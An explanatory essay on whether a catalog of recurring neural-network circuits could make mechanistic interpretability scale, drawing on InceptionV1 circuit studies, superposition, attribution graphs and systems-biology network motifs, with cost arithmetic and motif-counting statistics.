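# Whether a catalog of recurring circuits could make interpretability scale

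## Circuits, motifs and the idea of a catalog

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, which steps turn its input into its output. Researchers have explained many small pieces of networks in detail, often fewer than a dozen parts at a time, but the largest models are far too big to explain this way. Some of the explained pieces resemble one another, both within a network and across networks. This has led to a proposal to describe each recurring piece once in a catalog, and then to understand new and larger models by recognizing pieces that are already in the catalog.

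Systems biologists began a similar catalog in 2002, listing small patterns that recur in the networks through which genes switch one another on and off. After two decades of experience with it, biologists disagree about how much it explained.

### Features and circuits

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a typical design, each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. It outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights through many automatic adjustments, so engineers don't know in advance what any of them is for.

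A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more generally a direction does, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out one computation. This usage follows *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay that drew most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

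One of those examples is a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. The network's training photographs include about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons detect parts of dogs. Over three layers, one group of these neurons forms two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, so signs of a left-facing head suppress the right-facing detectors, and vice versa. Both pathways then excite the same neurons, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement "unioning over cases".

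The individual weights also fit this reading. Each connection in InceptionV1 is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the picture, and the "head with neck" detectors respond to a head only on the side where it should be. A network that ignored position could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The account is still incomplete, because more direct routes also run from parts of heads to the later detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways, and in 2020 the researchers had not yet tested their theory of the circuit by editing its weights.

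The same example shows why a diagram of a circuit isn't enough to explain it. A wiring pattern shows which parts connect to which, but not the signs and sizes of the weights. In this example, it is two cross-linked chains that meet at the end. A network with excitatory cross-links would have the same wiring pattern, but it would blur left-facing and right-facing heads together, whereas InceptionV1 sharpens the contrast between them. A mechanism is the wiring pattern together with its connection strengths and what it computes. Much of the dispute over catalogs is about whether the entries are wiring patterns or mechanisms.

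### Superposition and attribution graphs

Reading circuits neuron by neuron works only where each neuron has one meaning, and many neurons have several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. They also found a layer with a clean car detector, built from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and showed that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

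Superposition is the name for this storing of more features than there are neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on purpose in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network squeezes a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*,  *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative totals into zero. In one experiment *n* was 20 and *m* was 5, and some features mattered more than others to the network's score. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparse, meaning each was zero most of the time, the network stored more than five, at first by placing them in pairs that point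 in exactly opposite directions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others that share its dimensions. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, because they are seldom active together. Without the ReLU step, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left open how far the details carry over to real networks.

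Clean neurons seem to be rare in language models, so researchers now mostly use an auxiliary network to look for features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one to imitate the model's layers of neurons using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are easier to interpret than the original neurons, and they serve as the nodes of an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the model's output for one prompt. In their first example, the model has to complete the acronym of a made-up organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group", after the letter N. The graph shows three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the first letter of its word, and all three converge on features that promote "DAG".

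Attribution graphs have known limitations. Language models move information between words through a process called attention, and the graphs show what moved but not why it moved there. The graphs also rely on an imperfect imitation of the model. The largest imitation of the 18-layer model in the paper, run by itself, picked the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add what the imitation misses as unexplained "error" nodes, then prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes can remain. Other groups have still adopted the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, replicated and extended it.

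The more awkward limit for a catalog is that each graph describes one prompt, whereas a catalog entry has to hold wherever the circuit occurs. Writing an entry therefore requires reading a great many graphs, a job increasingly given to another model. *ADAG* (2026) tests an automatic describer on a circuit that people had already worked out by hand, which names the capital of the state containing Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) looks for circuits that aren't known in advance. Its pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs of short Wikipedia snippets and a language model rated how interesting they were. People then reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers and streams are active before the model completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentions water.

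### Network motifs in biology

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads to make a product, usually a protein. Some of these proteins, called transcription factors, attach to the DNA beside other genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell reads them. A transcription network is a diagram with an arrow from each transcription factor's gene to every gene that the factor controls. Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute compiled one for the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with 577 interactions between 116 transcription factors and 419 operons, where an operon is one or more genes that the cell reads as a unit.

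The group wanted to know whether such a tangled network is made of basic building blocks. *Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) defined a network motif as a pattern of interconnections that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomized ones. A program listed every connected group of three or four nodes and sorted the groups by wiring pattern, of which there are 13 for three nodes. As a baseline, or null model, it then built random networks in which every node kept its own number of incoming and outgoing arrows, and counted the patterns in those too. A pattern qualified as a motif if the chance of finding at least as many copies in a random network was below one percent.

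Two patterns qualified in both *E. coli* and yeast. In the feed-forward loop, A acts on C both directly and through B. In the bi-fan, two regulators each act on the same two targets. The test doesn't measure how strong an arrow is, whether it activates or represses, or what the group of genes does for the cell. A motif in this strict sense is therefore a wiring pattern, and it can qualify before anybody knows its function. Milo and colleagues acknowledged that a pattern could also matter a great deal to the organism and be too rare for the test to detect.

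Biologists have not always used "motif" in the strict sense. *Recurrent hypermotif regulatory circuits in developmental programs*, a study of developmental gene networks, still scores patterns against randomized networks. A review, *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, instead describes motifs as recurrent and functionally significant, and its simplest example is one factor that controls one gene. This pattern is a single arrow, which could never pass the 2002 test because the random networks contain exactly as many arrows as the real one.

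### The proposal for neural networks

Cammarata, who had learned of motifs in conversations about systems biology, brought the comparison to the OpenAI group. The 2020 essay borrows the word "motif" and acknowledges its origin. Olah and colleagues use "circuit motif" to mean a recurring abstract pattern. Their examples are unioning over cases, superposition, and equivariance, in which the weights of a family of detectors rotate with the orientation each one detects. They had noticed these patterns repeatedly in the circuits they studied, but they did not apply the statistical test from systems biology or compare the patterns' frequency with any baseline. Their motifs also describe what the circuit does, which makes them closer to mechanisms than to the wiring diagrams of Alon's group.

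"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested that studying motifs might in the long run matter more than studying individual circuits, and advised building a foundation of well-understood circuits first. The essay introduced the idea of a catalog separately, when discussing universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the strongest form of universality held, it said, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" to observe and catalogue across models. A catalog of circuits would go a step further than this catalog of features, because two networks can contain the same features and connect them differently.

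Universality is one of three claims that the essay labels speculative. The essay compares them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survived and one of which turned out badly wrong. Olah (2023) returned to the subject in *Interpretability Dreams*. He hoped that larger structure, such as families of related features, would keep enormous language models intelligible, but he again called the ideas extremely speculative. Nearly all his examples came from vision models, because superposition had made comparable structure much harder to find in language models.

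### Three things called recurrence

"Recurring circuit" can mean at least three things: a circuit that repeats within one network, one that appears in different networks, or one that is reused across tasks. These meanings need to be kept separate, but the literature does not always do so. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), defines a motif in a single sentence as a pattern repeated within a network and as one that emerges across models and tasks. Olah uses "motif" for repetition within one network and "universality" for repetition across networks.

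Alon's group measured how often a wiring pattern repeats within one network. A high count in *E. coli* shows that the pattern is common there, but it isn't evidence about other organisms. The count also ignores the signs and strengths of the connections, so it doesn't show whether the copies behave alike.

A mechanism is universal if it recurs across networks, even if it occurs only once in each and so isn't a motif within any of them. Testing for universality therefore requires comparing networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four vision models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, concerned a feature rather than a circuit. To show that a circuit recurs, they explained, one would have to match features over several layers in each model and then find the same weights between them.

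A component, such as a block of neurons, is reused across tasks when it appears in the circuits for many of them. Reuse looks more common when the components are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures reuse within a single task, as the share of one input's circuit that belongs to the task's consensus circuit. This share was much higher for whole components than for neurons, where it fell below 2 percent once the consensus threshold reached 75 percent. The paper adds that reuse alone does not establish that the shared circuit matters for the task. A reused component may also do different things each time. Ameisen and colleagues note that large components play many unrelated roles, and a catalog would need a separate entry for each role.

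For a catalog to make large networks understandable, the evidence has to answer four questions.

1. Do circuits recur? The answer may differ for wiring patterns within a network, mechanisms across networks and components across tasks, and for the first of these it depends on the null model.
2. Does the same pattern do the same thing each time? If behavior depends mainly on signs, strengths and surroundings, recognizing a pattern saves little work, because each copy needs its own investigation.
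3. Do a few entries cover most of a network? Even the curve detectors, among the best-understood features in InceptionV1, have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain. A catalog of common parts could be accurate and still leave out most of what a network does.
4. Do known parts add up to a known whole? This is the problem of composition, deriving the behavior of a larger system from the descriptions of its parts and their connections. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits. They offered this as an expectation, and no whole model had yet borne it out.

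## How reuse could reduce the work: the argument in theory

The argument for a catalog is that it saves labor, and simple arithmetic captures most of it.

### The cost of a catalog

Suppose a network contains *N* circuits and each takes *h* hours to explain. Explaining them one at a time costs *N·h* hours. Now suppose researchers first write a catalog of *K* entries at *H* hours each. An entry takes longer than a single circuit, because it has to fit every copy. If the catalog covers a share *c* of the circuits, and each covered circuit still takes *r* hours to recognize and check, the cost is

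*K·H* + *c·N·r* + (1 − *c*)·*N·h*

plus whatever it takes to work out how the circuits affect one another.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a network has 100,000 circuits that each take 10 hours to analyze, and a catalog has 200 entries that each take 100 hours to create. Recognizing and checking a circuit that the catalog covers takes six minutes.

| Coverage | Writing the catalog | Checking covered circuits | Explaining the rest | Total hours |
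|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catalog | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 228,000 |
| 95% | 20,000 | 9,500 | 50,000 | 79,500 |
| 99% | 20,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 39,900 |

When the catalog covers 80 percent of the circuits, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining work goes into circuits it doesn't include. Even if the catalog took no work to write or use, it could cut the total work by at most a factor of five. But it saves enough work to make up for the effort of creating it once it covers just over 2 percent of the circuits. A catalog can therefore be worth writing even if a large network would still take too much work to interpret.

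Coverage matters more for larger models. With ten times as many circuits and the same 200 entries, the total at 80 percent coverage rises from 228,000 hours to 2.1 million, because each additional circuit takes about two hours on average. At 99 percent coverage, each one takes about twelve minutes. With the original number of circuits, the total at 99 percent coverage rises from 39,900 hours to 129,000 if copies of a circuit differ enough that checking each one takes an hour.

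None of these totals includes interactions. Suppose each circuit affects ten others, and each pair takes an hour to work out. That adds 500,000 hours with or without a catalog, which reduces the saving at 99 percent coverage from 25-fold to less than threefold. The catalog would regain most of its advantage if interactions also came in types, so that working out how one entry affects another explained every instance of that interaction. Two hundred entries form only 20,100 pairs, counting each entry paired with itself. The saving therefore depends on coverage and interactions, and researchers can measure these only by trying to explain whole networks.

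Universality would spread the work of writing the catalog over many models. If it is mostly false, Olah notes, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. He also describes another approach to large models, having other AI systems do the analysis, which would lower *h* in the formula. If explaining a circuit from scratch took as little work as recognizing it, a catalog would save nothing. Olah would still prefer an analysis that people can carry out themselves, partly because an AI that audits other AIs must also be trustworthy.

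### Families of features

A catalog gains coverage most cheaply when one entry describes a whole family. The clearest case is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. There are ten copies of the same detector, each for a different orientation. When the picture rotates, the activity passes from one copy to another. Written as a formula, this equivariance is:

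*f*(*g·x*) = *g·f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *g* is a rotation, and *f*(*x*) lists how strongly each of the ten detectors responds at one position. Rotating the picture and then reading the detectors gives the same list as reading the detectors and then reordering the list. Researchers can test this by rotating pictures that activate one detector and recording how the others respond.

The connections have the same symmetry. Earlier curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. The spatial layout of the weights also rotates with the orientation. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four detectors a quarter-turn apart, chosen for their clean weights. If the symmetry were exact and the orientations evenly spaced, ten detectors feeding ten others would have 100 connections, but only ten would need separate explanations because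 the rest would be rotated copies.

Some circuits also repeat at different sizes. Small curve detectors combine into a small circle detector, and two layers later, large curve detectors combine into a large circle detector in the same general pattern. Olah and colleagues compare such repetition to a computer program in which the same function appears repeatedly. A programmer who notices this has to understand the function only once.

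The figures for the saving are rough. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies each detector at every position in the picture. Researchers therefore have one neuron to study for each feature, instead of the tens of thousands of copies at different positions that a biological visual system would have. Olah and colleagues consider this a key reason why understanding InceptionV1 is plausible at all. They suggest that a future network designed with the right additional symmetries might remove "another order of magnitude" of complexity from early vision, though this is a hope rather than a measured saving.

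Families are also most useful in the early layers, where the vast majority of features seem to vary by rotation, color, size or some combination of these. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as the two dog-head pathways, become common. An entry for a mirrored pair covers two neurons instead of ten. Someone also has to go through the neurons to find each family. Some families are missing members, and some members have slightly different connections. A researcher who assumed perfect copies would miss those differences, so some checking is still necessary.

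Olah hopes that families will make language models manageable in the same way. He points out that a large database can have far more entries than anyone could read and still be understandable because it has a structure. One possible family in language models consists of neurons that each respond to a particular word or word fragment in a particular language. With 1,000 words and 10 languages, two variables, word and language, would index 10,000 features. However, this example covers only the features and doesn't yet explain the circuits. In InceptionV1, the weights follow the same organization as the features, so one description can cover all ten curve detectors.

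### Why circuits might recur

One reason to expect circuits to recur is that networks trained on similar data have to solve similar problems. Photographs contain edges at every position and angle, so an edge detector that is useful in one place is useful in others. A vision network without the convolutional design learns the same edge-like filters repeatedly in its first layer, at different positions, orientations and sizes. Olah speculates that something similar holds for circuits in general. Training would find each universal circuit because it reduces a model's error. This argument is weaker for rare problems than for common ones, and rare problems may make up much of what a large model handles.

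Symmetry provides another reason, and in some cases a proof. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, showed that when a network as a whole respects a symmetry, each of its layers must respect it too, under certain conditions. A network that gives every photograph the same label as its mirror image illustrates the reasoning:

1. Flip all the weights in the first layer from left to right. The altered network now treats each photograph as the original treated its mirror image. Since the original gave both the same label, the two networks compute the same function.
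2. Assume that the function determines the weights, apart from the order of the neurons within each layer and, in some designs, their signs or scale. This assumption is called identifiability.
3. The flipped first layer must then be the original first layer with its neurons reordered. Up to sign and scale, every filter either has a mirrored partner or is its own mirror image.
4. The later layers must be compatible with this reordering, which carries the symmetry through to the output.

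The result depends on identifiability. Mathematicians have proved it for several kinds of network, including those that use the smooth, S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU. It remains a conjecture for deep ReLU networks such as InceptionV1, and is also unproven for deep networks with standard attention. The theory also doesn't cover skip connections, which let information bypass layers and are common in modern networks.

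Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny color photographs. In the second half of training, they added a penalty for treating mirror images differently. With tanh, the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had mirrored copies, sometimes with the sign reversed, as the theorem predicts. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters had a copy that was reversed in sign but not mirrored. Such a pair can pass a signal through the layer as if the GELU step weren't there, so the network can respect the symmetry without reordering any neurons. This happened most in the networks that learned to reproduce their input. Because GELU networks can depart from the theorem's prediction, the missing proof for ReLU-like networks matters in practice.

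Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee families. A layer in which every filter is its own mirror image satisfies the theorem but contains no copies. The theorem also concerns repetition inside one network, so it doesn't imply that two networks will develop the same circuits.

Different networks might still converge if a task has only a few good solutions. The most thorough theoretical work on this possibility comes from biology.

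### Two ways to adapt

Many cells respond to a change in their surroundings, then return to their earlier level of activity even though the change persists. Biologists call this adaptation. It keeps a cell sensitive to further changes, and bacteria rely on it when they swim toward food.

In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) searched for every way that three enzymes could produce adaptation. Enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can play any role in between. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, including itself. This makes 3⁹ = 19,683 possible diagrams, which show whether each link activates or inhibits as well as which enzymes are linked. In 3,645 of them the input never reaches the output, which leaves 16,038 to search.

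Ma and colleagues simulated each diagram with 10,000 settings of its reaction constants, about 160 million circuits in all. They raised each circuit's input by 20 percent, and the circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20 percent and then settled within 2 percent of where it had started. About 0.01 percent of the circuits passed. They counted a diagram as robust if it passed with more than ten of its 10,000 settings, and 395 diagrams did.

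All 395 contained at least one of two structures. One is a negative feedback loop in which B acts as a buffer. In a simple version, C activates B and B inhibits C. Under the right conditions, B changes at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = *k*(*C* − *C*\*)

where *k* is a constant and *C*\* is a fixed level that doesn't depend on the input. B keeps rising while C is above that level and keeps falling while C is below it, so the system can come to rest only when *C* = *C*\*. Engineers call this integral control, and cruise control in cars uses the same principle.

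The other structure is what biologists call an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the two routes from A to C have opposite effects. A activates C directly, but it also activates B, which inhibits C. If B settles at a level proportional to A, the two effects on C cancel in the long run. C still responds at first if the direct route is faster.

Both structures need particular reaction constants. In the feedback design, the enzymes that act on B must be nearly saturated, meaning they work at nearly full speed however much material is available. In the feed-forward design, one reaction on B must be saturated while the rate of the opposing one stays proportional to the amount of B. An entry for adaptation therefore describes a mechanism, including its reaction constants as well as its structure.

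The search is strong evidence that adaptation has few solutions, but it started with a function and looked for circuits that perform it. Someone reading an unfamiliar network has to start with the circuit and infer its function. Of the 16,038 diagrams, 11,070 contain a negative feedback loop and 2,916 contain an incoherent feed-forward loop, but only 395 adapted robustly. Finding one of these loops in a cell is therefore weak evidence that the cell uses it to adapt.

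Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009) observed in *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, a commentary published with the study, that the search explored less than 4 percent of the possible range of constants. They added that the supporting mathematics, which assumes small disturbances, might miss behavior far from a steady state. Later work is consistent with the main finding. A different search method, from *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data*, favors simple networks and recovered 31 of the 395 diagrams, all within the same two classes.

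A real cell has hundreds or thousands of molecules, far more than three enzymes. *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) replaced the search with a proof that any network that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning consists of modules from two classes, one built on feedback and the other on parallel routes that cancel. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Araujo and Liotta, 2023) extended the result to individual chemical reactions.

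There are only two classes partly because each is very broad. A module can contain other networks at many points, and a module in the feedback class can spread its control over several linked loops. Recognizing a module in a large network therefore means finding the few controlling molecules and checking how they react.

The proof also gives rules for connecting modules. For example, a module can receive a signal from an outside molecule without losing its ability to adapt, provided that the molecule returns to a fixed level. Such a rule would reduce the work the formula assigns to interactions, because nobody would have to simulate each combination separately. So far this holds only for adaptation, which *Robust homeostasis of cellular cholesterol* describes as the only robust biological function with a universal solution of this kind.

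### A design table for biology

Wendell Lim and Chao Tang, who had worked on the three-enzyme search, wanted to do the same for other functions. *Design Principles of Regulatory Networks* (Lim, Lee and Tang, 2013) proposed a "biological design table" that would list the core functions of cells, such as switching between two stable states, oscillating, and adapting, along with the networks that can carry them out. Biologists could use the table to interpret natural networks, and engineers could use it to build new ones.

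Lim and colleagues derived three predictions from the idea. Distantly related organisms should have evolved the same networks for the same functions. Searches through all possible networks should find only a few that can perform each function. And engineers should be able to build working circuits from the same designs, even with parts that didn't evolve for the purpose.

They found some support for each. On the second point, computer searches had found a small cluster of solutions in nearly every case. On the third, engineers had built an oscillator from three genes in a ring, each repressing the next. It oscillated, but irregularly. Later designs with added positive feedback were much more regular and resembled natural oscillators.

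However, we can learn little about coverage from this evidence. Researchers had mostly searched for simple functions that already had well-understood natural examples. Lim and colleagues left open which functions an organism needs to stay alive, and without that list nobody can tell what share of a cell the table would describe. They also accepted that a network diagram alone doesn't determine function, since the same diagram can behave quite differently when its constants change. A useful table would have to map those constants too, and Lim and colleagues didn't know whether the boundaries between functions would be clear.

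### The periodic table as a standard

Lim and colleagues compared their design table to the periodic table of the elements and called the analogy "imperfect but instructive". Olah's group made the same comparison for visual features. An element's position in the periodic table reflects its atomic number and the arrangement of its outer electrons, so a chemist can predict roughly how it will bond without calculating how its electrons behave.

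Dmitri Mendeleev also used the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. In 1871 he left a gap below silicon for an element with an atomic weight of about 72. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886, and its atomic weight is 72.6.

Chemistry has advantages that a circuit catalog may lack. Atoms of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a chemist doesn't have to check each one. The periodic table also covers all ordinary matter. Even so, the table doesn't explain large structures by itself. Knowing which elements make up hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, doesn't explain how it picks up and releases oxygen.

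A catalog entry would deserve the comparison only if it predicted how a new copy of a circuit behaves before anyone studied that copy in detail. A researcher who recognized a curve circuit in an unfamiliar model should be able to say in advance which images will activate it and what the model will no longer do once the circuit is ablated. If such predictions often failed, *r* would approach *h*.

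A catalog should also predict parts that nobody has found yet. Feature families seem well suited to this because a missing orientation leaves an obvious gap, but training may never have produced the missing neuron in InceptionV1, whereas germanium existed before chemists found it and filled a gap in the periodic table. Olah and colleagues tried a better test by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but it developed counterparts to several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the informative result is that the same kinds of feature appeared. They regard this as a successful prediction, although the comparison was qualitative.

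Biology's best entry supports a sharper prediction about missing parts, because it also rules out other structures. Suppose biologists find that a three-enzyme pathway adapts robustly, but their diagram of it contains neither of the entry's two structures. Then either the diagram lacks a link or the pathway breaks one of the model's assumptions. Artyukhin and colleagues suggested using maps of function and structure in this way to find missing links. The work described so far includes no comparable entry for a neural network circuit.

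The hardest predictions concern combinations. Chemists can often tell from two elements what compounds they will form. The equivalent for circuits would be predicting how modules behave when combined. Araujo and Liotta's rules make this possible for adaptation, but Lim and colleagues didn't assume that it would be possible in general. A module that works in isolation may behave differently once other modules use its output. Researchers would then have to study it again in each new setting, and even a complete catalog would leave most of the work of understanding interactions still to be done.

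## Counting wiring patterns against random networks

A catalog saves work only if circuits recur, and this condition is easier to check than the others. A program can count the wiring patterns in a network diagram without knowing what any part does. The count alone means little, because any network with enough arrows contains some feed-forward loops by chance. So Alon's group compared each count with the counts in random networks, and much of the later dispute is about which random networks to use.

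### How the count works

The method has four steps.

1. A program goes through the arrows one at a time, looks at every node connected to either end, and records the wiring pattern of each connected group of three nodes, then of four. Four nodes allow 199 patterns, compared with 13 for three.
2. The program rewires the network. It picks two arrows at random, say P → Q and R → S, and swaps their targets, which gives P → S and R → Q. It skips the swap if either new arrow already exists. After enough swaps the wiring is random, but every node keeps its number of arrows in each direction.
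3. It counts the patterns in the rewired network, then starts again, until it has counts from 1,000 random networks.
4. For each pattern, it works out how far the real count lies from the random average:

*Z* = (*N*ᵣₑₐₗ − *N*ᵣₐₙ𝒹) / *SD*

Here *N*ᵣₑₐₗ is the count in the real network and *N*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 is the average over the random ones. *SD*, the standard deviation, measures how much the count varies from one random network to the next.

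Swapping can destroy a loop without changing how many connections any gene has. Suppose A controls B and C, and B also controls C. A swap might redirect A's arrow from C to another gene and give C a different regulator in place of A. The loop is gone, but A still controls two genes and C still has two regulators. Keeping these counts fixed matters because transcription networks have hubs, factors that control dozens of genes and take part in many patterns simply because they have so many connections.

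A four-node pattern can also look frequent merely because it contains a frequent three-node pattern. To prevent this, the random networks for four-node patterns have to match the real network's counts of all 13 three-node patterns too. The program described in Milo and colleagues' *Supplementary Web material* keeps swapping arrows. It always accepts a swap that brings the 13 counts closer to the real ones, and becomes steadily less likely to accept any other swap.

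The same supplement adds two conditions to the 1 percent threshold. A motif must occur at least four times with entirely different nodes, and its count must exceed the random average by more than 10 percent. Without the second condition, a pattern with a tiny excess could qualify whenever the random counts hardly varied.

### Loops in bacteria and yeast

Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, counted 40 feed-forward loops in the bacterium. The random networks in the follow-up study by Milo and colleagues had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With these rounded figures,

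*Z* = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11

The published value is 10, because the group calculated it before rounding. The same study gives these results for *E. coli*, yeast and the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*:

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Random average ± SD | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
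| Yeast | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| Worm neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Worm neurons | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |

Converting a *Z* of 10 into an extremely small probability assumes that the random counts follow a bell curve. They don't always, as Schmidt, Weiss and colleagues (2012) point out in *An Analytical Approach to Network Motif Detection in Samples of Networks*. For *E. coli*, it is safer to say that fewer than one in a thousand random networks had as many loops as the real one.

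Shen-Orr and colleagues also used the signs of the arrows to separate coherent feed-forward loops, in which the direct and indirect routes push C the same way, from incoherent ones. Of the 40 loops, 34 were coherent, against 4.4 ± 3 in the random networks, and 6 were incoherent, against 2.5 ± 2. The *Z*-scores are about 9.9 and 1.75. The wiring pattern as a whole passed the test, but the incoherent version, which can produce adaptation, would miss the 1 percent threshold, because Shen-Orr and colleagues put the probability of so many incoherent loops at about 3 percent.

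The 40 loops are also not all independent. The count includes each controlled operon separately, but the loops belong to only 22 systems, with 10 different factors in the role of A. The 40 operons are fewer than one in ten of those in the network, so the pattern can account for little of what the cell does even though it is almost six times as common as expected.

Comparison with random networks can also show that a finding is less significant than it looks. The *E. coli* diagram contains no feedback loops apart from factors that regulate their own genes, but more than 80 percent of the random networks had no such loops either, so their absence is weak evidence of a design principle.

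### Superfamilies

*Z*-scores tend to grow with the size of the network, so a higher score doesn't mean that a pattern matters more. In the 2002 study, for example, three digital multiplier chips with 122, 252 and 512 nodes contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops. Their random versions average about one loop each, whatever the size. The *Z*-scores are therefore 9, 18 and 38, although the largest chip has no more loops per node than the smallest.

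To compare networks of different sizes, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004), used a significance profile. It rescales a network's *Z*-scores so that only their relative sizes matter:

*SP*ᵢ = *Z*ᵢ / √(Σⱼ *Z*ⱼ²)

Some apparently unrelated networks had very similar profiles, and the group sorted them into superfamilies. The transcription networks of microorganisms belong to one superfamily. Protein signaling networks, the gene networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons belong to another. Web links and social networks form a third, and word-adjacency networks from different languages form a fourth. Alon told Rockefeller University Press' *All in the network family* that he wanted to break a network down into "elementary circuits and building blocks", as an engineer would.

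The superfamilies are a real regularity, but they may not reflect function. Power grids, protein structures and geometric networks (artificial networks that connect nearby points) all belong to the same superfamily. Geometric networks don't compute anything, so similar profiles can come from similar constraints on the wiring.

Profiles can sometimes separate networks that do different jobs. In the 2002 study, bi-fans were motifs in both forward-logic chips and multipliers, but the five forward-logic chips also had many feed-forward loops, while the multipliers had feedback loops. These differences only distinguish broad kinds of network, so an engineer who wanted to know what a particular chip calculates would still have to trace its circuits.

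### Which random networks?

Rewiring preserves each node's number of connections but randomizes almost everything else. *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues, 2004) argued that this biases the test when a network has a spatial layout. Neurons in *C. elegans* connect mostly to their neighbors. If A connects to B and B connects to C, all three are probably close together, so A is likely to connect to C as well. Rewiring ignores distance and breaks up these triangles, so the real network has more of them than the rewired networks do, even if evolution never favored them.

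They demonstrated the problem with an artificial network. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid, added arrows at random with a probability that fell with distance, and compared the result with 2,000 rewired versions. Feed-forward loops, bi-fans and "bi-parallels", in which one node reaches another through two separate intermediates, were all over-represented, with *Z*-scores above 2. Alon's group had reported the same three patterns in the worm. The artificial network also reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns fairly well, which surprised them because they had not tried to model a real nervous system.

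Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also tested networks grown by preferential attachment, a rule under which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. By the standard test, the networks had too many feed-forward loops when the arrows pointed from older nodes to newer ones, and too few when the arrows pointed at random. A biologist would have wrongly concluded that evolution favored the loop in the first case and opposed it in the second.

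Alon's group replied in *Science*, and *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, by Itzkovitz and Alon, derived mathematically which patterns geometry alone produces. In a large geometric network, every pattern with at least as many connections as nodes becomes a motif, but most real networks have only some of these motifs. Geometry also fixes certain ratios between patterns. In the simplest version of the model, feed-forward loops outnumber three-node feedback loops by three to one, regardless of the number of dimensions or how quickly connections thin out with distance. In the worm, the ratio is about 22 to one.

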